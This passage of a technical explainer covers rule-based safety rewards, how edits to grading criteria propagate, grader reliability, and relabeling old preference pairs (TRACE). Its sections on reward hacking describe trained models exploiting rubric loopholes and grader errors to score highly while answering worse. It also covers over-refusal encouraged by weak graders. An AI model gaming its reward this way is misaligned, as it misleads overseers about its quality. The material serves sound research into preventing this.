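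Each class also supplies a feature, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define the class and rescaling the results so that the five classes add up to 1. Suppose the grader assigns a probability of 95% that a refusal apologizes, 90% that it states an inability to help and 80% that it adds nothing else. Those three propositions alone give a product of about 0.68, so a low probability for any one of them lowers the value for the whole class. Hard refusals have 20 features in total, soft refusals 23 and full answers 18.

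The rule-based reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the method adds it to the reward model's score:

$$R_{\text{tot}}(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

$x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $r(x,y)$ is the score from the helpfulness reward model. $N$ is the number of features, $\phi_i(x,y)$ is the value of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight, which can be positive or negative. Reinforcement learning raises the total, $R_{\text{tot}}$.

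The weights have to be large enough to keep a helpful but dangerous answer from getting the highest reward, but not so large that they outweigh what the reward model has learned about good writing. To find suitable values, the team had a language model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. One was ideal, two had randomly chosen flaws and one had forbidden content. The propositions also serve as instructions for writing these responses. For example, a developer can ask for a refusal that criticizes the user. The grader and other automatic filters check that each response has the intended traits, and the model rewrites any that don't. Nobody has to label these comparisons because the ranking rules already determine which response is better.

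The best weights are those that minimize the hinge loss, a penalty for pairs in which the better response does not lead by enough:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y_a,\,y_b)\in D}\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(x,y_a)\big)$$

The set $D$ contains $|D|$ comparisons, and in each one the rules rank $y_a$ above $y_b$. The weights, written together as $w$, affect the loss through $R_{\text{tot}}$. If $y_a$ scores at least one point higher than $y_b$, the penalty is zero, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would keep falling as the lead grew. If $y_a$ leads by only 0.4, the penalty is 0.6, and if it trails by two points, the penalty is 3. OpenAI describes the aim as enforcing the safety preferences without changing the total score more than necessary.

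The fitting takes minutes on a laptop because each response type has about 20 weights, and about 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. The developer can test the reward before training the model by counting how often a flawed response outscores the ideal one in comparisons not used in the fitting. With the largest grader, this happened in 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for full answers. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) includes the fitting script and some example data, so outsiders can try this step.

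### The padlock question before and after an edit

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks how to pick a named padlock. The reward model considers only helpfulness and gives full instructions 3 points, a partial answer 2 and a refusal 0.5. The old rule forbids any help, so the developer penalizes responses for which "the response answers at least part of the request" is true, using a weight of −3.5. After the revision, the developer swaps in "the response gives step-by-step instructions for the named product" and leaves the weight alone. If the grader is certain of every judgment, the totals are:

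| Response | Reward model's score | Total under the old proposition | Total under the new proposition |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partial answer | 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Full instructions | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The partial answer moves from last to first because the penalized statement is no longer true of it. Each response scores at least one point higher than the next, so the hinge loss is zero and the old weight happens to still work.

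The edited rule would not work if the grader were unsure whether a response breaks it. If the grader gives only a 60% probability that the full instructions count as step-by-step, the penalty shrinks to 2.1 points and the full instructions score 0.9, more than the refusal. Raising the penalty weight to about 5.8 would restore the refusal's one-point lead over them. But if the grader also gives the partial answer a 30% probability of breaking the rule, that weight cuts the partial answer's score to about 0.25, below the refusal's. A weight of 4.5 would still put the three responses in the right order, but each would lead the next by only 0.2 points or less, so a small grading error could reverse them. No weight gives both one-point leads, so the developer has to improve the wording or the sample judgments in the grader's prompt to get them.

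The weights also depend on the reward model. If a new version scored full instructions at 5 points instead of 3, they would outscore the refusal again, and the developer would need to refit the weights even though no rule had changed.

### Tracing four edits to the lock rule

The first edit is meant to close the "padlocks of this type" loophole. The developer rewords a proposition to cover any instructions detailed enough to open the named product.

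In the second edit, the developer adds a proposition: the response suggests a legitimate alternative, such as calling a locksmith.

The third edit changes the response type for a category. Suppose the content policy already has a separate category for general questions about locks, and the developer changes its response type from hard refusal to full answers.

The fourth edit adds a category to the content policy, for questions about copying electronic car keys.

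Mu and colleagues do not trace individual edits like these, but the way the parts of their method depend on each other implies the following work:

| Part | Reword a proposition | Add a proposition | Change a response type | Add a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader prompt | Rewrite one | Write one | Update the policy text in the prompts | Update the policy text and add sample judgments |
| Gold set | Relabel that proposition | Label the new proposition; add responses that have the trait | Add full answers about locks | Add responses about car keys |
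| Synthetic comparisons | Recheck; replace any that change rank | Add responses with and without the trait | Regenerate for the category | Generate for the category |
| Weights | Refit | Refit with one more feature | Refit | Refit |
| Training prompts | Keep | Keep | Relabel and check the balance | Collect new ones |
| Prompt classifier | Keep | Keep | Keep if it already detects the category | Extend and test |
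| Demonstrations | Replace any that now fail | Replace if the trait is required | Replace refusals with answers | Create new ones |
| Reinforcement learning | Run again | Run again | Run again | Run again |

The first two edits are close to what people usually mean by editing a rule. The developer spends most of the effort on the grader's prompt and the gold set, checking whether the grader applies the new sentence as intended. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) also treats rewriting and adding as separate repairs. During training, its system compares the highest-scoring response with a strong reference answer. If the response has exploited a loophole, a language model either rewrites the criterion or adds a ban on that behavior. Breaking one of these bans sets the whole reward to zero, regardless of credit on other criteria, whereas a new proposition in a weighted sum only adds or subtracts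 points.

Changing a category's response type leaves most propositions unchanged but applies different ranking rules to the same prompts. It also changes how many training prompts call for each type of response. In the original experiments, soft refusals had poor style when the training data contained only about a quarter as many prompts for them as for full answers. Raising the number of soft-refusal prompts to about the same level as full-answer prompts improved the style without harming the other safety measures. A developer that moves a large category from one type to another may have to rebalance the prompts in the same way.

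Adding a category is the most demanding edit because it affects the prompt classifier, the model that sorts users' requests into the content policy's categories. The category determines which ranking rules apply, so a sorting error can make even a perfectly accurate grader reward the wrong behavior. When Mu and colleagues compared their automatic labels with labels from people, the people agreed with 85% of the automatic labels calling for a full answer, 90% of those calling for a hard refusal, and 96% of those calling for a soft refusal. If no existing classifier recognizes car-key questions, the developer has to build one, perhaps by writing instructions for a language model and checking its choices.

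The full lock revision falls mostly in the last two columns because it splits one category in two and adds a new response type, the partial answer. Partial answers need their own ranking rules, synthetic comparisons and weights. The developer could state this revision in two sentences but would have to redo every part in the table.

OpenAI made a similar change when it replaced many refusals with limited answers, and it altered more than the list of response types. Yuan and colleagues instructed the model that produced demonstrations to choose among a direct answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. They also used a different reward formula in reinforcement learning:

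$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

For response $i$, the reward multiplies a helpfulness score $h_i$ by a safety score $s_i$, both between 0 and 1. A response with a safety score of 0 therefore gets no reward, whereas if the scores were added, high helpfulness might outweigh the safety penalty. A polite refusal can still score well if it offers useful alternatives. Switching from adding to multiplying takes more than editing the criteria, and a developer with an additive reward might find that a new type of response requires that switch.

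### How the finished models compared

The main experiment compared three chatbots, each about the size of GPT-4. The developers trained the first only for helpfulness. They also trained the second on their human safety data, which they had corrected so that it no longer made the model refuse everything. For the third, they replaced the human safety data with the rule-based reward and synthetic demonstrations. All three started from the same helpfulness data, and the developers used the same safety prompts in reinforcement learning for the two safety-trained models.

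For the human evaluation, researchers on the team judged responses without knowing which model had written them. They used flagged requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and 198 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers labeled 283 of the prompts as ones the model should answer and 70 as ones it should refuse.

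A separate automatic test used five responses to each of 790 unsafe WildChat prompts. Three tools checked the responses for unsafe content: the team's own propositions, the moderation model it used to select prompts, and Meta's Llama Guard 2.

| Measure | Helpful-only training | Human safety data | Rule-based reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Human evaluation* | | | |
| No unsafe content | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
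| Allowed requests not refused | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| F1 score | 95.8 | 91.7 | 97.1 |
| *No unsafe content on WildChat* | | | |
| Team's propositions | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Moderation model | 73.7% | 99.0% | 95.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 95.2% |

The F1 score combines the two human-evaluation measures:

$$F_1 = \frac{2SU}{S+U}$$

where $S$ is the percentage without unsafe content and $U$ is the percentage of allowed requests that the model did not refuse. It gives both measures equal importance and falls sharply if either one is low. The rule-based model has the best score because it is nearly as safe as the model trained on human safety data and refuses far fewer allowed requests. A developer that considers one dangerous answer worse than several needless refusals could reasonably prefer the human-data model, which produced no unsafe content in this evaluation.

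The WildChat results strengthen that case. All three tools rated the human-data model safest. They flagged 4% to 5% of the rule-based model's responses as unsafe, compared with about 0.2% to 1.2% of the human-data model's. Every prompt in this test was unsafe, so the test did not penalize models for refusing too readily. On XSTest, by the team's automatic measure, the rule-based model refused 0.5% of the harmless questions and the human-data model refused 4.5%.

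The rule-based model's 1.3-point lead over the helpful-only model is less certain than its lead over the model trained on human safety data, because the two scores have standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7 points. In this evaluation, the helpful-only model was already fairly safe and rarely refused allowed requests. It did much worse on the larger set of unsafe WildChat prompts, where the rules clearly helped. All three models performed about equally well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

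The experiment compares finished systems and does not measure how long it takes to update a trained chatbot after a rule change, either with edited criteria or with new human labels. The two safety-trained systems also differ in more than their rewards, since one learned from demonstrations that people wrote or chose and the other from synthetic ones. The results support using rule-based rewards for this kind of safety training, but the claim that updates are faster rests on how the method works and on the team's experience of correcting mistakes. Mu and colleagues report that a better grader prompt applies to all the data at once, while a change to annotators' instructions can mean discarding labels and collecting them again.

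OpenAI later moved from its older refusals to limited answers. To compare the two approaches, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training. Outside reviewers compared the models' responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, against 87% for the older approach, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. A model can therefore be trained to use a revised response type without becoming less safe. But the policy, demonstrations and reward all changed together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing the criteria.

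### Experiments that edit a criterion and retrain

Three papers from 2026 come closer to isolating the effect of an edit, because they change the text of the criteria and train a model with the changed version. None of them revises a content policy or measures how much working time the edit saves.

The clearest result comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which trains a small language model to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum over a list of criteria as the reward. Training raised the model's score on criteria of the same kind from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which assess whether the answer suits the patient's situation. The model had learned to earn easy points by giving long lists of advice, which sometimes made an urgent referral hard to find.

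The experimenters then added one criterion to every list, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. After retraining, the average score on the physicians' criteria was 34.2. The three runs with the new criterion scored between 33.7 and 34.5, compared with 24.3 to 28.4 for the three without it. The checklist score did not fall. Adding one criterion can therefore move a trained model in the intended direction, although this one recovered less than a third of the loss. The new criterion also closely resembles what the physicians' criteria measure, so the experiment tests whether the model learned the added rule more than whether its answers improved in general.

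The same paper shows how a developer can catch some problems before paying for training. The experimenters altered answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the original lists, naming a medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test raised it by 0.3. With the new criterion, naming an item without analysis raised the reward by only 3.0 points, and recommending the test lowered it by 4.6. But deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by 0.9 points before the edit and by 0.5 after it, so the new criterion did not strengthen the penalty for omitting that advice.

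Changing how the reward combines criteria can matter as much as adding a criterion. Tripling the weight of the critical criteria, along with smaller changes to other weights, left the physicians' score at 25.3. Grouping the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, so that a group counted only if all its members passed raised the score to 34.9. Mu and colleagues' class features work similarly, because multiplying the probabilities makes it hard for a response to count as ideal if it fails one requirement. But their total reward is still a sum, so a high helpfulness score can offset a weak safety penalty.

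Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a much smaller edit in *RubricOpt*. They trained a model on preference pairs while showing it a written list of good and bad traits, which they removed for testing. No grader scored responses during this training, so the method differs from a rule-based reward. The edit added seven words to clarify when a factual claim needs a source. They continued training from the same starting model twice, once with the old text and once with the new, using the same data, settings and random seed.

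Further training raised the model's score on a reasoning benchmark from 14.96 to 18.05 with the old text and to 17.80 with the edited text. The extra training explains the gain, and the edit made a difference of −0.25 points. On a test of conversation, the edited version scored 0.4 points higher than the unedited one, but another comparison of open-ended answers barely changed. A developer that retrains after an edit also needs to retrain with the old text for comparison, or it may credit the new wording with the effect of more training. These benchmarks measure general ability, so they don't show whether the model became more careful about sources.

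Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, repeatedly reworded criteria during reinforcement learning on medical tasks. One example criterion is that the response "considers the patient's location". A model can pass by mentioning that guidelines differ between regions, even if the criterion's writer wanted it to ask where the patient lives. After each stage of training, their system proposes clearer wording and accepts it only if it improves the grader's agreement with reference judges and preserves the requirement's original meaning. The system revised about 45% of the criteria for one set of health conversations, including changes to the labels that track how a criterion depends on the facts of a case. Keeping the criteria's descriptions and weights fixed lowered the final score by 3.2 points on a difficult health benchmark and by 4.4 on a dental imaging benchmark.

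These edits clarify a requirement instead of changing it, so they most resemble the first column of the table of lock edits. The timing of the edits seems to have mattered too. When Fan and Yoon trained again using only the final version of the criteria, they recovered 5% of the full method's improvement on the health benchmark and 21% on the dental one. They suggest that a criterion helps most when it addresses the mistakes the model is making at that stage. They ran each configuration only once, so chance may explain part of the gap. Still, the result is a reason for developers to test an edit on the model they intend to update, since the same wording may work differently at another stage of training.

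## Whether the grader follows the edited wording

A grader follows an edit if its verdicts change on the responses the edit covers and stay the same on all others. Average accuracy can hide a failure to do this. If only 20 of 1,000 test responses should get a different verdict after the edit, a grader that ignores the new wording could still score 98%.

Two separate measures are more useful. Let $A$ be the responses whose correct verdict changes and $U$ the responses whose verdict should stay the same. Then

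$$\text{uptake} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[v_{\text{new}}(y)=v^*(y)\big] \qquad \text{spillover} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{y\in U}\mathbf{1}\big[v_{\text{new}}(y)\neq v_{\text{old}}(y)\big]$$

where $v_{\text{old}}$ and $v_{\text{new}}$ are the grader's verdicts under the old and new text, $v^*$ is the correct verdict under the new rule, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 when the statement in brackets is true. A perfect grader has an uptake of 1 and a spillover of 0. Graders also disagree with themselves when they read identical text twice, a problem that *JudgeSense* (2026) raises for its own test of 880 items in two wordings. A developer therefore has to run the old text twice to learn how much spillover is just noise.

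### Reversing a criterion

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a grader follows edited criteria. For each of 1,000 medical conversations, a language model reversed the meaning of one criterion while the response stayed the same. The grader, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for responses by one model and 32.2% for responses by another.

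The ideal reversal rate may be lower than the 100% the team assumed. If a criterion asks for a drug recommendation and its reversal asks for advice against the drug, a response that never mentions the drug fails both. But the same grader reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of pairs where the criterion stayed fixed and the response changed from meeting it to violating it, so its errors were not limited to edited criteria.

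Stronger graders respond much more to the text. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had Claude models grade reports on security weaknesses in invented cloud-computing accounts. They had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every yes-or-no check. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 96% of correct reports when a person had written the checks and 4% when another Claude model had. The model-written checks required extras, such as advice on fixing a weakness, that were not part of the task. Grading with a smaller or larger Claude model changed these rates by only a few percentage points.

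The experiment compares whole checklists instead of small edits, and all the graders come from one company. Still, it suggests that a recent, capable grader will apply most of what a developer writes, including requirements that the developer didn't intend.

### Old concepts and old examples

A grader associates words such as "protest" or "instructions" with certain meanings before it reads a developer's definitions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested whether written definitions override those associations. They used three collections of political texts that people had sorted into categories: news reports of protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party platforms. They then reassigned the definitions so that the label "rally", for example, might have another category's definition.

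With no examples in the prompt, Mistral-7B followed the reassigned definitions for 11% of the protest reports, 13% of the violence reports and 3% of the platform sentences. It kept the original labels for 56%, 21% and 30%. The remaining answers matched neither version. In a smaller test with one reassignment, Llama-3.3-70B, a model about ten times larger, followed the new definitions for about a quarter of the protest and violence reports and none of the platform sentences.

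Training two smaller models on the original human labels made them 5 to 29 percentage points more likely to keep those labels in all three collections. The training reliably improved adherence to the new definitions in only one of the six combinations of model and collection. A developer that trains its grader on verdicts made under an old content policy could therefore make the grader more likely to repeat outdated labels.

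In a further test, the team added 8 to 20 labeled examples to each prompt and swapped the definitions of two common categories, such as protest and rally. The team first kept the examples' old labels, then relabeled them to match the new definitions. The table gives the F1 score, a measure of labeling accuracy from 0 to 1 that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

| Model and texts | New definitions, old example labels | New definitions, relabeled examples | Original definitions and labels |
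|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, protests | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B, political violence | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Mistral-7B, party platforms | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, protests | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, political violence | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, party platforms | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |

Relabeling the examples raised F1 by 0.114 to 0.401, although the definitions and the example texts stayed the same. In most comparisons, accuracy was still somewhat lower than on the original task.

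A developer therefore has to edit the examples along with the rule. The grader's prompt for the old lock rule might include a general explanation of lock picking with the verdict "breaks the rule". If the developer rewrites the rule but keeps that example, the prompt contradicts itself, and the grader may well follow the example. Deleting all the examples would remove the contradiction but could make the grader less accurate. With the original definitions, adding relevant examples raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the violence reports from 0.548 to 0.774.

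The audit used open models that are now fairly old, and swapping two labels is stranger than most real edits. The swap tests whether a model applies a new pairing of names and definitions, not whether it applies a boundary that has moved. A yes-or-no criterion also has no category names for the grader to confuse, but the words inside it can cause similar trouble. If a developer redefines "instructions" to exclude general explanations, the grader may keep using the everyday meaning. It is probably safer to describe what the response must not contain, such as an ordered list of actions that would open the named lock.

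### Harmless rewording and new grader versions

Graders' scores can also change after edits that should not affect them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of scoring scales while keeping the description of each level. A grader that relied only on the descriptions would give equivalent scores, apart from its usual noise, but the reversal affected every tested grader to some extent. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026), reordering or paraphrasing criteria also shifted scores, mostly for methods that fed the raw text directly to the grader.

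A developer might try to solve this by clarifying the wording until several graders agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, did this with five graders from three companies, using an editing model to rewrite the clauses on which the graders disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the graders rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

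Clarifying a rule can also change it. When Asgari and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to review the hand-written security checks for ambiguity and gaps, it added new requirements. After four rounds, the share of correct reports that passed had fallen from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another. A developer that lets a model clarify its criteria therefore needs to test the revised version as it would a new rule.

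Scores can shift when the developer switches to a newer grader, even if the written criteria stay the same. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several models score the same machine-learning research proposals against the same criteria. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction could align their scores. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different explanation for each.

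Rewording Mistral-Small 3.2's prompt without changing its meaning partly restored the spread of scores. The same rewording had no effect on the previous version, so a phrase that is safe with one grader may cause problems with the next version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) likewise found no consistent direction in five updates to models that score essays.

Zhang and Yang recommend checking a new grader with about 200 calls on a varied set of known cases before relying on it. When they tried this on the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations. The difference was 0.73 on a larger pool, so the small check detected the problem but understated it. A developer should also avoid changing the grader and the rule at the same time, since it would then be hard to tell which change had moved the scores.

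### How accuracy depends on the grader's size

Mu and colleagues measured how well graders of four sizes judged their propositions, using a gold set of 518 responses that the researchers labeled themselves. The largest grader was about the size of GPT-4. The table also gives each grader's ranking errors, in which a flawed response outscores the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Mean accuracy | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, soft refusals | Ranking errors, full answers |
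|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 23.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 17.3% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

The smallest grader did worse than a coin toss. Accuracy also varied a lot between propositions. The large grader recognized threatening language 99.6% of the time, but its lowest score was 82.9%, for judging whether a response fully complied with the request. It was also relatively weak at noticing that a response suggested specific solutions (86.2%) or gently encouraged the user to seek help (87.9%).

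Larger graders were not always more accurate. In judging whether a response states an inability to comply, the small grader was 94.4% accurate, the medium one 29.1% and the large one 98.3%. A developer that replaces its grader with a cheaper model should therefore check accuracy on every proposition, since the cheaper model can get one mostly wrong and still have a decent average.

Larger graders also produced chatbots that refused fewer allowed requests, while safety stayed about the same. Mu and colleagues suggest that small graders mainly encouraged refusing. The ranking errors fit this explanation, because small graders handled hard refusals far better than full answers. A weak grader is especially risky for a revision like the lock rule, which is meant to replace refusals with answers. That revision also depends on judging how fully a response answers the request, where even the large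 grader made the most mistakes.

The accuracy figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers tuned the grader's prompts by hand on the same gold set. The figures also apply only to the wording the researchers tested. *PReMISE* (2026) treats a grader and its criteria as a single measuring instrument, so a developer that edits the criteria has to measure the accuracy again.

### Narrow questions and whole policies

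Agreement between graders is another reason to use narrow propositions, besides higher accuracy. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities such as clarity and detail. Even when two models preferred different responses overall, they agreed on the separate qualities in 85.9% of the comparisons analyzed. This figure excludes two models that were strongly swayed by the order of the responses.

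Much of the overall disagreement came from how the models weighed the qualities. Naming the important qualities in the prompt did not give the team direct control over those weights. Fitting the weights to reference labels, without changing the models' narrower judgments, raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Using separate propositions lets the developer set how much a missing apology matters compared with a dangerous detail, rather than leaving that balance to a grader that reads the whole content policy.

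Separate questions also make it easier to edit one criterion without affecting the verdicts on the others. When Asgari and colleagues put the same check into a shorter or longer list, 2.1% to 3.5% of the answers changed, close to the 0% to 3.2% that changed when they reran the same list. Adding a criterion therefore barely changed the verdicts on the others. There is no similar assurance when editing one paragraph of a long policy, because the grader gives a single verdict on the whole text.

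Narrow questions can still be hard. Models agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time when their overall choices differed. Requiring a response to pass every check also compounds small mistakes. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and the mistakes are independent, $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of good responses pass them all. On one set of answers and summaries, ten separate checks passed 41% of those that people had judged faithful to their sources. The same ten checks, written as one paragraph for an overall verdict, passed 75%. A weighted sum is less sensitive to single mistakes, but Mu and colleagues' class features multiply probabilities and so have a milder version of this problem.

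### How training exploits a loophole

Even a grader that follows the new text perfectly will reward bad responses if the text has a gap. For example, a response that uses the "padlocks of this type" loophole in the lock rule avoids the penalty and, with the invented scores used earlier, beats a partial answer by 3 points to 2.

Suppose the model initially gives the loophole response once in 100 tries and a partial answer the other 99 times. Under the earlier formula for the best achievable balance, with $\beta$ at 0.2, a one-point lead multiplies the odds of the loophole response by $e^{5}$, or about 148, so it would then appear about 60% of the time. A reviewer who read 20 responses before training would probably not have seen it.

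In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how this kind of exploitation grows. They trained a small model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own list of grading criteria. In some runs the grader was GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed much more often with a panel of three leading models. They used the panel only to check the results, not for training.

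Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for science, so a growing share of the apparent progress was false. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upward.

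The grader gave false credit in three kinds of cases, which were about equally common: the response met only part of a criterion with several requirements, implied something without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the required point. The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting a criterion such as "explains how locks work and how people pick them" into two would keep the grader from crediting both parts when a response meets only one.

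A stronger grader did not help with gaps in the criteria. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of prompts when judging by the criteria, but preferred the original model's answers for 78.4% when judging overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the criteria's weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to correctness or to leaving things out.

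These runs used fixed criteria, so they don't compare an edited criterion with an unedited one. But a newly edited criterion has been tested less than one already used in training, so its gaps are more likely to be unknown. The developer would choose between Li and colleagues' two repairs based on the gap. The "padlocks of this type" response exploits a flaw in the wording, so the developer would rewrite the criterion. If a response gave the safe explanation and then linked to a video on opening that padlock, the developer would add a new criterion.

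Grading each response several times would not fix either problem. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the response's real quality, $B$ is the grader's systematic bias and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Averaging repeated scores reduces the noise but leaves the bias, which training can still exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same weakness throughout. Dropping 30% to 50% of them worked best. A developer would probably want to exempt safety bans, since the model could otherwise earn full reward for a dangerous answer whenever the ban happened to be missing.

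### A before-and-after test for one edit

A developer can look for these failures before training by giving the grader matched responses that differ only in the feature the edit concerns. For the lock rule, one response might explain how pin-tumbler locks work in general. Its twin would contain the same explanation followed by steps for opening the named padlock. The test then has five steps:

1. Write matched responses on both sides of the new boundary, and add some that the edit shouldn't affect. Keep all of them out of the grader's prompt.
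2. Have people who know the revised policy label every response under both the old and the new rule.
3. Run the old text twice with the same grader to measure its noise.
4. Run the new text with its updated examples, then run a paraphrase of the new text that keeps its meaning.
5. Compare the verdicts separately for each kind of response.

Take the earlier edit, in which the penalized proposition changes from answering at least part of the request to giving step-by-step instructions for the named product. The results might look like this, again with invented numbers:

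| Response | Cases | Wanted answer, old text | Wanted answer, new text | Grader gives wanted answer, new text |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| Partial answer | 40 | Yes | No | 34 |
| Full instructions for the named padlock | 40 | Yes | Yes | 37 |
| Full instructions for "padlocks of this type" | 20 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Refusal | 40 | No | No | 40 |

The grader is right in 116 of 140 cases, or 83%, but the errors in different rows need different fixes. The grader may still answer "yes" for six partial answers because the prompt contains an old example. The errors in the third row come from the wording, since the grader applies the sentence literally and the developer meant something broader. Using the broader wording suggested earlier would be better than changing the grader.

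To compare two versions of the wording, the developer can count the responses that each version grades correctly and the other grades incorrectly. Asgari and colleagues use an exact McNemar test, which gives the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, if both versions were equally good. If the new wording corrects 12 verdicts and introduces no errors, that probability is $2 \times (1/2)^{12}$, or about 0.0005. If it corrects five and introduces two errors, the probability is about 0.45, and the developer needs more cases before choosing.

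A single overall accuracy figure can be badly misleading when most test responses are flawed. Using one of Asgari and colleagues' lists, the grader passed only 5.6% of correct reports, yet it would have scored 89% on a test set in which nine in ten reports were flawed. Letting a model write the test cases and decide the right verdicts is also risky. When the team tried this with the same list, the grader agreed with the model's intended verdicts on at least 71 of 72 reports in every round. It still failed 94% of the correct reports, because the model had written its test cases to the same mistaken standard as the list.

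The test can only catch problems that its cases cover. Asgari and colleagues accepted one revision because it changed no verdicts in the four invented accounts they used for checking. In the other eight, it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%. Responses also change as training proceeds, so a developer should add recent ones to the test, especially those that score unusually well. *HarnessRL* (2026), a system that edits criteria during training, compares the current and proposed criteria on the same recorded responses while holding the model fixed, so any difference in scores comes from the edit or the grader's noise.

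## Re-scoring old preference pairs under a revised policy

Once a grader passes a before-and-after test, the developer can use it to relabel existing preference pairs under the revised policy, as well as to score new responses. The prompts and responses stay the same, labels change where necessary, and training continues on the corrected pairs. This compromise suits a developer whose safety training already relies on preference pairs and who doesn't want to rebuild it around written criteria.

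The most detailed version is TRACE (Triage and Re-align by Alignment Conflict Evaluation), which *The Realignment Problem* introduced in November 2025. It trains the chatbot directly on the relabeled pairs, without a separate reward model.

### How TRACE sorts old pairs

An AI judge reads the new policy and decides, separately for each response in a pair, whether it complies. The two verdicts determine how TRACE treats the pair:

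| Response chosen under the old policy | Response rejected under the old policy | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Violates the new policy | Complies | Invert: train on the pair with its label reversed |
| Violates | Violates | Punish: make both responses less likely |
| Complies | Either | Retain: keep the model close to its old behavior |

TRACE has a punish group because both responses in a pair can be wrong under the revised policy. After the lock revision, for instance, TRACE would invert pairs in which a refusal beat a general explanation and punish pairs that compare two refusals of a general question.

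The judge decides only whether a response is allowed, so TRACE cannot record that one allowed response is now better than another. *The Realignment Problem* places pairs with two compliant responses in the retain group. If the revised rule permitted explanations of lock picking but still allowed refusals, TRACE would preserve the model's old refusals. To reduce over-refusal, a developer therefore has to write the policy so that a needless refusal counts as a violation.

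### The training objective

Let $y_c$ be the response chosen under the old policy and $y_r$ the rejected one. For any response $y$ to a prompt $x$, define

$$d(y) = \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the update. The value is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Each group of pairs has its own loss:

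$$L_{\text{invert}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[d(y_r) - d(y_c)]\big)$$

$$L_{\text{punish}} = -\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, d(y_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta\, d(y_r)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{retain}} = D_{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\big)$$

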